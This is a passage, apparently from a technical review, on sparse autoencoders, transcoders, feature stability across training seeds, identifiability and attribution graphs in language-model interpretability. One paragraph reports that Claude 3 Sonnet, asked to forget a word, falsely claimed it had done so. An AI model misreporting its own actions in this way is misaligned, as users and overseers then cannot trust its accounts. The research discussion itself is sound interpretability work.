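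Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the weights in several ways and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated it. The scores for these judgments were similar for random and trained networks in many settings, especially with the larger models. They fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that "file" no longer had a consistent representation.

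A likely reason is that text is sparse before a model processes it. Each position contains one token out of tens of thousands, and even a random network gives each token its own direction. These directions have to overlap, as they do in a model's output layer, so an autoencoder that finds them has correctly recovered features in superposition. But they are features of the text, and the network hasn't learned them.

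Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between trained and random models. In trained models, each latent's activity was spread over a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model builds up more abstract concepts. This didn't happen in random models. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess-playing models, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

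The random networks therefore cast doubt on the average interpretability score, which doesn't distinguish a latent for the token "file" from a latent for programming errors. They do much less to explain away latents like the one for programming errors. They also can't explain steering, since a random network doesn't produce sensible text to steer. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if the feature can be described well in words.

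### Directions that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder has to learn the right directions to score well. They noticed that after 5 per cent of training, an autoencoder already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, although most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B in which each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. In a stricter version, the directions couldn't move at all.

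The table gives their results for one layer and one type of autoencoder, averaged over three runs. In the probing tests, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five most informative latents, and guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers swap latents to change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, the model should output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

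| Test | Fully trained | Close to random start | Fixed random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The restricted autoencoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

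The conclusion seems right, but the paper's claim that the restricted versions match full training is too strong. Across all the models, layers and restrictions compared, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. The gap in probing is also fairly large with five latents.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves training considerable freedom. A direction with that similarity to its random start has turned 37 degrees and can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction that training selects. Two random directions in this model's 2304 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02, so an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature would reflect a great deal of learning. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a component of 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69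 and the editing score to 0.68, while probing with one latent stayed at 0.64.

A simpler explanation for the interpretability score is that it depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the restriction applied only to the decoder. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7. That is more than one might expect from random directions, but far below the result of full training.

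The result from artificial data is harder to answer. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3200 features at random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features, with one finding 3 out of 3200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, TopK found 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

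With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference in each readout in this test is typically about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 times the strength of an active feature. With 160 active features in Gemma's 2304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26 times, so autoencoders may do better on language models than on this test. But the test shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations reasonably well even when most of its directions are wrong, and nobody can check a language model's dictionary against a list of the model's true features.

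### What steering and surprises add

Defenders of the method can reply that they have always relied on other evidence besides reconstruction and average scores. Their best evidence is that individual latents have the effects their meanings predict, including some latents nobody was looking for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and the model claimed that it had. One of the latents active just before its answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers raised this latent to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. They say they might not have predicted this latent.

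An unexpected latent is useful evidence because researchers who test only for the concepts they expect can miss the ones the model uses. Templeton and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for linear representations of black and white pieces, and the network seemed to have none. Others later found that it represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Using an autoencoder wouldn't have required assuming that the network represented pieces by colour.

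But steering doesn't show that autoencoders find better directions than other methods. For a few latents, Templeton and colleagues built directions from the same handful of examples by subtracting the activations for texts without the concept from those for texts with it. Most of these directions failed to steer the model as intended. However, the team didn't rigorously compare their latents with established steering methods, and Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which simpler methods often did better than autoencoders on practical tasks, including steering.

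The other reply is that training methods are improving. Newer designs avoid some known faults, such as strengths that are too low. The TopK result also shows that whether an autoencoder finds the true features can depend on its design. But the improvement doesn't carry over reliably. On Gemma-2-2B, restricted versions of the TopK autoencoder came about as close to full training as those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and don't reject the method itself.

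### What success and failure mean for storage

The results from the 512-neuron layer come closest to supporting the storage claim. If just 15 per cent of its 3636 usable latents were separate features, the layer would represent more features than it has neurons, which no rotation could explain. The ratings make this plausible, since a typical latent had a clear meaning, but a latent can have a clear meaning without being a separate feature. One of the larger dictionaries for this model has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical text. Each might combine two features, "the" and the context, like the "French and code" latent. Counting latents therefore overstates the number of features by an unknown amount.

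The results still make the storage claim more likely. Without overlapping storage, it would be surprising to find so many latents that are clearer than the neurons, sparsely active and, where researchers have tested them, connected to the output in the expected way. The results support the unit claim less strongly, because latents are less specific at low strengths and the decoder's design allows only one strength per direction. Whether the latents belong to one definite larger model depends on whether different dictionaries agree. The computation claim needs evidence about how latents in one layer produce those in the next.

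The failures are limited evidence against the storage claim. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the claim was true by construction, and most of the autoencoders still missed almost all the features. A poor dictionary can therefore mean that training failed, that the dictionary was too small or that a one-step encoder was too weak, even if the features are there. But this makes the claim hard to refute with autoencoders, because anyone can attribute the unexplained variance to rare features that a larger dictionary would find. We can test that explanation with the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. If larger dictionaries kept adding latents for rarer concepts at the predicted rate but the unexplained variance stopped falling, the remaining variance would probably not come from sparse single-direction features.

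## Do different reconstructions agree on one larger model?

The uniqueness claim says there is one definite larger model behind a network. If so, good dictionaries should converge on the same latents no matter how many latents researchers allow, which random weights they start from or which texts they use.

The order and scale of a dictionary's latents are arbitrary, since doubling a direction's length and halving its strength gives the same reconstruction. Researchers therefore match latents before comparing dictionaries, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and often count a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so a match is very unlikely to be chance. But matched latents aren't necessarily the same, because directions 45 degrees apart also count as a match.

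### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several more specific latents often replace a single one. They call this *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, they found three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

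Splitting may not give a more detailed view of the same thing, because the training objective can reward it even if there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data consisting of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

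In *feature absorption*, a latent for a general concept stays off on some examples because a more specific latent represents that concept there instead. Suppose that a model has perpendicular unit vectors w₁ for "starts with S" and w₂ for the word "short", so it represents "short" as w₁ + w₂. Reconstructing this vector from separate latents for w₁ and w₂ takes a total strength of 2, while a single latent along w₁ + w₂ needs only 1.41. If the encoder of the "starts with S" latent reads along w₁ − w₂, the latent stays off for "short" but still has the right value for other words that start with S. The reconstruction is equally exact and the penalty on total strength is lower, so training favours a latent for "starts with S, unless the word is *short*".

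Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma-2-2B. One latent responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". When they removed the latent for "short" at that word, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply, while removing any other latent had little effect.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of dictionary size by training eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding a latent tended to reduce the reconstruction error if its similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. For example, the dictionary with 1536 latents has one for "make sure", but the closest latents in the dictionary of 768 have a similarity to it of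 only about 0.3. Of the 1536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768.

The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. This is compatible with the uniqueness claim, because a dictionary that listed only some of one larger model's neurons would also include more of them when researchers enlarged it.

The latents that did have counterparts are more of a problem, because some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once. This suggests that larger dictionaries combine concepts as well as dividing them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one latent. The sparsity penalty favours this, as it did with "French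 and code", but the dictionary then has no latent for blue.

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. It used about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents" per direction and explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

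Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries can often be divided further. That may be right, but their test can't distinguish a latent that combines several concepts from one that represents a single concept and has a direction similar to those of related concepts. In the word network of Prieto and colleagues, related words had similar directions even though each was a separate feature. A single Einstein neuron in the larger model could also have a direction close to those for science and Germany, and the unexplained 45 per cent of the variance could contain what is specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues add that the second autoencoder reconstructed only decoder weights, without a test of activations or interventions.

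### Dictionaries that differ only in their random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They matched each latent to a unique partner in the other autoencoder, choosing the set of pairs with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

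Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For two dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the share was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the data better than one that fell to zero.

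Latents that appeared in more dictionaries were easier to interpret on average, but some that appeared in only one were also interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test, but the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10. An interpretable latent can therefore be missing from an equally well-trained dictionary.

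Other studies found more agreement.

| Study | Model | Number of latents | Type of autoencoder | Latents with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3072 | Penalty on strength | 94% |
| Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | TopK | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | TopK | 42% |
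| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | TopK | 30% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because only Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match as well. But the pattern fits their other experiments, in which agreement fell when they used more latents or allowed more to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Agreement was also higher for autoencoders with a penalty on activation strength than for TopK autoencoders. High agreement doesn't show that the latents are right, though. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK was the only type that recovered nearly all the true features when the features were equally common.

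There is less evidence on the choice of training text. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed determined both the starting weights and the text samples, and training was robust to a change of seed. But the comparison used only two seeds, and according to Shi and colleagues, one of the paper's variants, trained only to preserve the model's output, learned different features with each seed.

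### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer and calculated how often each latent from one run reappeared in the other 95. Many latents reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The latents that rarely reappeared were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and their automatically generated descriptions mentioned word fragments much more often.

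Removing unstable latents also did much less damage than removing stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions of the next token. This was true even though four times as many unstable latents were removed, to make up for the difference in how often the two kinds were active.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Suppose that one run describes a four-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another run uses

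(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

The directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same subspace, but every direction in one set has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 or -0.5 with each direction in the other. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared latents. If the activations in this subspace are sparse in one of the two descriptions, that is a reason to prefer it, but otherwise the choice is arbitrary.

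To test this explanation, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the unstable latents of one run from their directions. It worked almost as well on other runs, so the unstable latents must lie in similar places each time. But by the paper's measure, they effectively use about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions. Even a randomly chosen subspace of that size would contain 60 per cent of a typical vector's squared length, so we should expect some overlap between the subspaces of different runs even by chance.

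Latents with matching directions may also affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the output changes in the same way when a latent is removed as when its match from another training run is removed. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### When activations determine the dictionary

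Dictionaries could disagree because training failed to find the right answer or because several answers fit the data. *Identifiability* theory gives conditions under which only one answer fits. Here the data are activation vectors h = Wx, and we know neither the directions (the columns of W) nor the neuron values in x. At best, the data can determine W up to the order and scale of its columns.

In the easiest case, only one feature is active at a time. Every activation vector then lies on one of d rays from the origin, one per feature, and enough data would reveal the rays. If two features are active at a time, the vectors lie on planes, and the feature directions are the lines where many of these planes meet. More generally, the data determine the dictionary under the following conditions:

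- Every vector is an exact sum of at most k feature directions.
- Any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a mixture of the others.
- The data contain enough different combinations of features, at varied strengths.
- Competing dictionaries have the same number of latents and the same limit k.

The second condition ensures that no vector has two descriptions. If x and x′ were different but each had at most k active features and produced the same vector, then W(x − x′) would be zero, so some mixture of at most 2k directions would cancel out.

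The triangle of French, baseball and code violates this condition when two concepts can be active at once, since four directions in a plane can't be independent. If we know the three directions, we can still recover the strengths. But we can't find the directions from the activation vectors alone if pairs of concepts occur together at many different strengths. The vectors then fill the plane, and we could turn the whole triangle by 20 degrees and still rebuild every vector exactly with at most two latents.

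Any 2k directions are independent if every overlap is smaller than 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.026 for k = 20. The autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues allowed 64 active latents, which would require overlaps below 0.008. No dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can meet this requirement, because the Welch bound implies at least one overlap of 0.035 or more. The dictionary can still be unambiguous, since directions with larger overlaps can also be independent. Groups of 128 random directions in 768 dimensions almost always are. But when the reconstruction is only approximate, directions that nearly cancel can cause much the same ambiguity as directions that cancel exactly.

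Latents in trained dictionaries overlap much more than the smallest possible amount. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared the largest overlap in several dictionaries with a level that is achievable in theory, √(20 ln d/m) for d latents in m dimensions. This level is lenient, at about 0.5 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, but the dictionaries often exceeded it. Lee and colleagues attribute the excess overlap to the autoencoders. Splitting could also contribute, since the latents that replace a broader one tend to have similar directions.

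Language models probably violate the other conditions too. Dictionaries leave part of the activations unexplained, so we don't know that each vector is an exact sum of a few directions. Nobody knows the right number of latents. Some combinations also never occur. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so the data contain w₁ and w₁ + w₂ but never w₂ alone. From these vectors, we can't tell whether the model's second feature is "short" by itself or "short" together with its first letter. Absorption can therefore result from combinations missing from the data as well as from a fault in the training objective.

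Even if the data did determine the dictionary, training might not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement in their study to the many local optima of the training loss, solutions that no small change can improve. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which even the best solutions of the training objective contain the true features only if the activations are extremely sparse.

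### Two networks as projections of the same features

Two networks with very different activations could still be projections of the same larger model. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how different they would look. One standard measure computes how similar a network's activation vectors are for each pair of inputs, then correlates these similarities between networks. If both networks store the same n features in m neurons through unrelated random projections, the score is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two such networks with 1000 features and 100 neurons each would score only about 0.1, although a perfect match scores 1. They could even score lower than two networks that shared only some of their features but compressed them less.

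In simulations, the researchers could undo this effect. They gave two networks the same 1024 artificial features, with 32 or 64 active at a time, and trained an autoencoder on each network's activations. When the layers were wide enough for compressed sensing to recover the features, the autoencoders' latents matched across the two networks much better than the raw activations did. The match was almost as good as with autoencoders trained with access to the true features.

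This removes one objection to the uniqueness claim, because different neurons no longer count as evidence of different features. But the simulations were built with a single true list of features. The comparison also used linear regression, which measures how well a weighted mixture of one set of values predicts another. A good score shows that two sets of latents contain much the same information, but the sets could still divide it up differently, as in the four-dimensional example.

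The evidence from pretrained networks is much weaker. Liu, Issa and colleagues compared layers of two families of vision models, DINO and CLIP, but no language models. For most pairs of layers, one network's latents predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, with a shared set of latents and an objective that rewarded reconstructing one network's activations from the other's latents. There were also twice as many latents as neurons, which gave the regression more predictors. Both choices favour the latents, so the result is consistent with shared features but doesn't show that separate reconstructions would converge on them.

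### One larger model, several, or none in particular

The disagreement between dictionaries could mean that a definite larger model exists and current methods recover it imperfectly. It could also mean that a family of larger models describes the network at different levels of detail. Or the larger model could be only a useful description, with several equally good versions and no fact about which is correct. These interpretations make different predictions.

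| Reading | Same size, different seeds | Different sizes |
|---|---|---|
| One definite larger model | Agreement becomes nearly complete as methods improve | Larger dictionaries add missing latents and keep the correct ones |
| A family of larger models | Agreement is high at each suitable size | Larger dictionaries divide the latents of smaller ones |
| A useful description | Different dictionaries remain equally good on every test | No size is special, and latents need not fit inside one another |

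Some of the evidence supports the idea that there is one definite larger model. Agreement rises with longer training, and the latents that most runs share account for most of the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these dictionaries came close to the usual explained variance. Agreement falls in larger dictionaries, which seems to be evidence against one definite larger model, but these dictionaries also contain rarer latents, which are learned from fewer examples.

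A family of larger models would produce both the splitting of the base64 latent and the 94 per cent agreement between small dictionaries. But a dictionary with a latent for each coloured shape and none for blue is not just a more detailed version of one with separate latents for colours and shapes. If large dictionaries often combine concepts in this way, they don't form a simple sequence from coarse to fine.

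Paulo and Belrose favour treating a dictionary as a useful description of the model. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a definite set of units exists, and recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. To show that no single larger model is the right one, researchers would need dictionaries with different latents that predict the model's behaviour equally well, including its response when someone changes those latents. The unstable latents in GPT-2 are poor candidates because they have so little effect on the output. For now, the case for one definite larger model is reasonable for concepts that are common and strongly affect the output, but weak for rare concepts, which would probably account for most of the larger model's neurons.

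## Can the larger model's connections be recovered too?

A dictionary of latents lists what a layer represents, but the larger model would also have connections between its neurons. To test the computation claim on a language model, researchers must work out how latents in one layer produce latents in later ones, and whether the original model depends on the same steps.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

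Transformers have two main kinds of layer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process each token separately. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Both add their output to the residual stream.

A sparse autoencoder leaves an MLP layer's neurons in place, so the effect of a latent before the layer on a latent after it passes through all the neurons' activation functions and changes with every input. A *transcoder* replaces the neurons. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

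Each latent i of a transcoder reads along one direction, eᵢ, and writes along another, dᵢ. If we leave attention aside, latent i contributes

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of latent j in a later layer, where fᵢ is the strength of latent i. The strength depends on the text, but the dot product is the same for every text. This dot product is the *virtual weight* between the two latents, and it corresponds to a connection between two neurons of the larger model. If a latent for Dallas has a strength of 3 and its virtual weight to a latent for Texas is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of the Texas latent.

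Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. That result may depend on the training recipe, because Shi and colleagues report that a team at Google found transcoders worse than autoencoders in all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that it compared.

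### Putting the latents in place of the neurons

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed *cross-layer transcoders* in *Circuit Tracing*. Each latent still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Models often amplify the same information repeatedly across layers, and ordinary transcoders need a new latent for each repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version replaced with latents in the first layer.

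Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with such a transcoder gives a *replacement model*. It is the closest existing attempt to write down the larger model, because its units are sparsely active, many of them have a clear meaning, and the virtual weights between them are explicit.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
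| Active latents per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

For the 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the researchers chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, a faithful copy of the larger model should agree with the original much more often.

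To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, which takes three things from the original model's run on that prompt. An error term at each layer and token adds whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, stay fixed at their original values, as do the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly. The error terms would guarantee this match for any transcoder, however bad, so the match is not evidence for the latents.

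With these parts fixed, the input of each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can have millions of contributions, so the researchers keep only the parts of the graph that most influence the output. This typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent.

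### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

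The researchers grouped latents with related meanings by hand and found the following route through the graph:

1. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas.
2. Latents for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" latents, which favour the names of capitals in general.
3. The Texas and "say a capital" latents together activate "say Austin" latents, which raise the probability of "Austin".

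The graph also contains shortcuts, so this two-step route is only part of the explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the route in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents, hardly changed the "say a capital" latents, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

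In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They identified latents for California using a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect that answer if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Some of the other effects are less informative than they look. The researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed at altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effect of one group on the next follows almost automatically from the directions used to draw the graph. The weakening of Texas when Dallas is suppressed is therefore weak evidence, and the change in the model's answer is much better evidence. The researchers also often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal strength because setting them to zero had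 too little effect, which suggests that the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

The Texas step is also a group of several latents that the researchers put together, rather than a single neuron of a larger model. Ameisen and colleagues show that a concept can lack a single latent of its own. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. As the transcoder grew, individual latents covered fewer of the prompts. Feature splitting in autoencoders poses the same difficulty for the unit claim.

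### Why addition takes an intermediate step

Arithmetic allows a more complete check, because researchers can try every pair of two-digit numbers and see exactly when a latent is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku gets 95 for "36+59=" by combining two kinds of path. One kind computes the approximate size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit, using a latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

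Latents of this kind are necessary. If each number makes its own contribution to a latent's input, then

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A latent that is active for 1+4 and 2+3 has a positive left side, so it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. No latent can therefore recognise "the sum is 5" in one step. The model first needs latents for particular combinations, which are similar to the ANDs in the theoretical constructions, and a later layer can then combine them.

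Suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would make the last digit 2. So the graph correctly separates the last digit from the size of the sum, but it doesn't predict every answer.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a latent that marks text following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step determined which tokens the attention layers took information from. The researchers found many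 prompts for which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

This gap matters for the claim about computation because the larger model would need to compute for itself which tokens to combine. A replacement model that keeps the original attention layers doesn't express that computation in single-concept units.

### Connections that exist only because directions overlap

An attribution graph covers one prompt, while the larger model's connections should be the same for all prompts. Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, which makes them candidates for these connections, but many of them are *interference weights*, which appear between two latents only because their directions overlap.

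The earlier example with three concepts in a plane shows how they arise. Suppose that in the larger model, French activates "say a French word", baseball activates "say a player's name" and code activates "say a bracket", each with a weight of 1, and that there are no other connections. The observed model has to send all three signals through two dimensions. If the next layer reads them along the same directions, the virtual weights are the overlaps:

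| From | To "French word" | To "player's name" | To "bracket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

French text suppresses brackets in the observed model, but the larger model has no such connection. Someone who read this table without knowing the larger model would wrongly infer one.

In this table, we could ignore the smaller weights. In a language model, interference is usually small, but there are far more pairs. Suppose 10 million latents write to a 4000-dimensional residual stream in random directions. Their virtual weights to a given later latent would typically be about 0.016 in size, but about 16,000 would exceed 0.05 by chance. If that latent had about 100 real connections, as in the earlier estimate based on the number of weights, a real connection of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from the thousands of false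 ones.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in small networks with known features. They first used the toy model of storage, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. This network only has to pass each feature on unchanged, so every connection between different features is interference. In two such networks trained from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then trained networks to imitate a larger layer with random sparse connections, using 128 features in 16 dimensions. In these networks, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them.

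Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, it is the difference between an observed virtual weight and the weight the larger model would have. Under the second, it is a whole virtual weight whose removal doesn't make the network's predictions worse. We can't apply the first definition to a language model without knowing the larger model. The second requires a separate test for every pair of latents, and 30 million latents form hundreds of trillions of pairs.

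Cheaper filters use how often and how strongly latents are active together. The one in *Circuit Tracing* multiplies the virtual weight by the average strength of the first latent, giving more weight to tokens on which the second is strongly active:

score = (dᵢ · eⱼ) × average(fᵢfⱼ) / average(fⱼ)

For example, a virtual weight of 0.8 between latents that are never active together scores zero, while a weight of 0.3 scores 0.15 if the first latent's weighted average strength is 0.5. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a latent for naming games this way, many more of the top connections made sense.

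The filter also removes real connections that keep a latent inactive. In Haiku, for example, latents for well-known people suppress "can't answer" latents. This suppression means the two kinds are rarely active together, so a filter based on joint activity would discard the connection. In their toy networks, Olah and colleagues found such filters better at keeping the most important connections than at finding all the real ones. They describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

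Their note also gives a reason to doubt that a network's weights are a projection in the same sense as its activations. Suppose the larger model doubles each of two features, using a separate weight of 2 for each. If the observed model stores the features in opposite directions along one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both. The larger model's two weights add up to 4, so the observed weight is their shared value rather than their sum.

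### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4096 latents and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million in total.

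The token "IN", which occurs in words like "ACETYLCHOLINE", had its largest direct virtual weight to the output "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. This is good evidence of interference because the meanings of tokens are known, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of a dictionary. However, like the overlaps Liu and colleagues measured in output layers, it concerns tokens and doesn't show that hidden concepts overlap in the same way.

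Turner and colleagues then ranked the virtual weights by their estimated effect on the model's output probabilities. Removing the weakest 70 per cent raised the prediction loss by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But when they kept only 1 per cent, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

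In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights improved predictions on average, although many of these effects were tiny. This is a problem for the idea that the larger model is sparsely connected. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most useful 2.4 per cent of the weights would account for 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, more than the model's parameters can specify independently. Either most of the connections follow from simpler rules, or tokens and these latents are the wrong units. They favour the second explanation and suggest that units such as languages or parts of speech might need fewer connections.

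### The same output by a different route

A transcoder learns to match a layer's outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which take different steps to return the same list.

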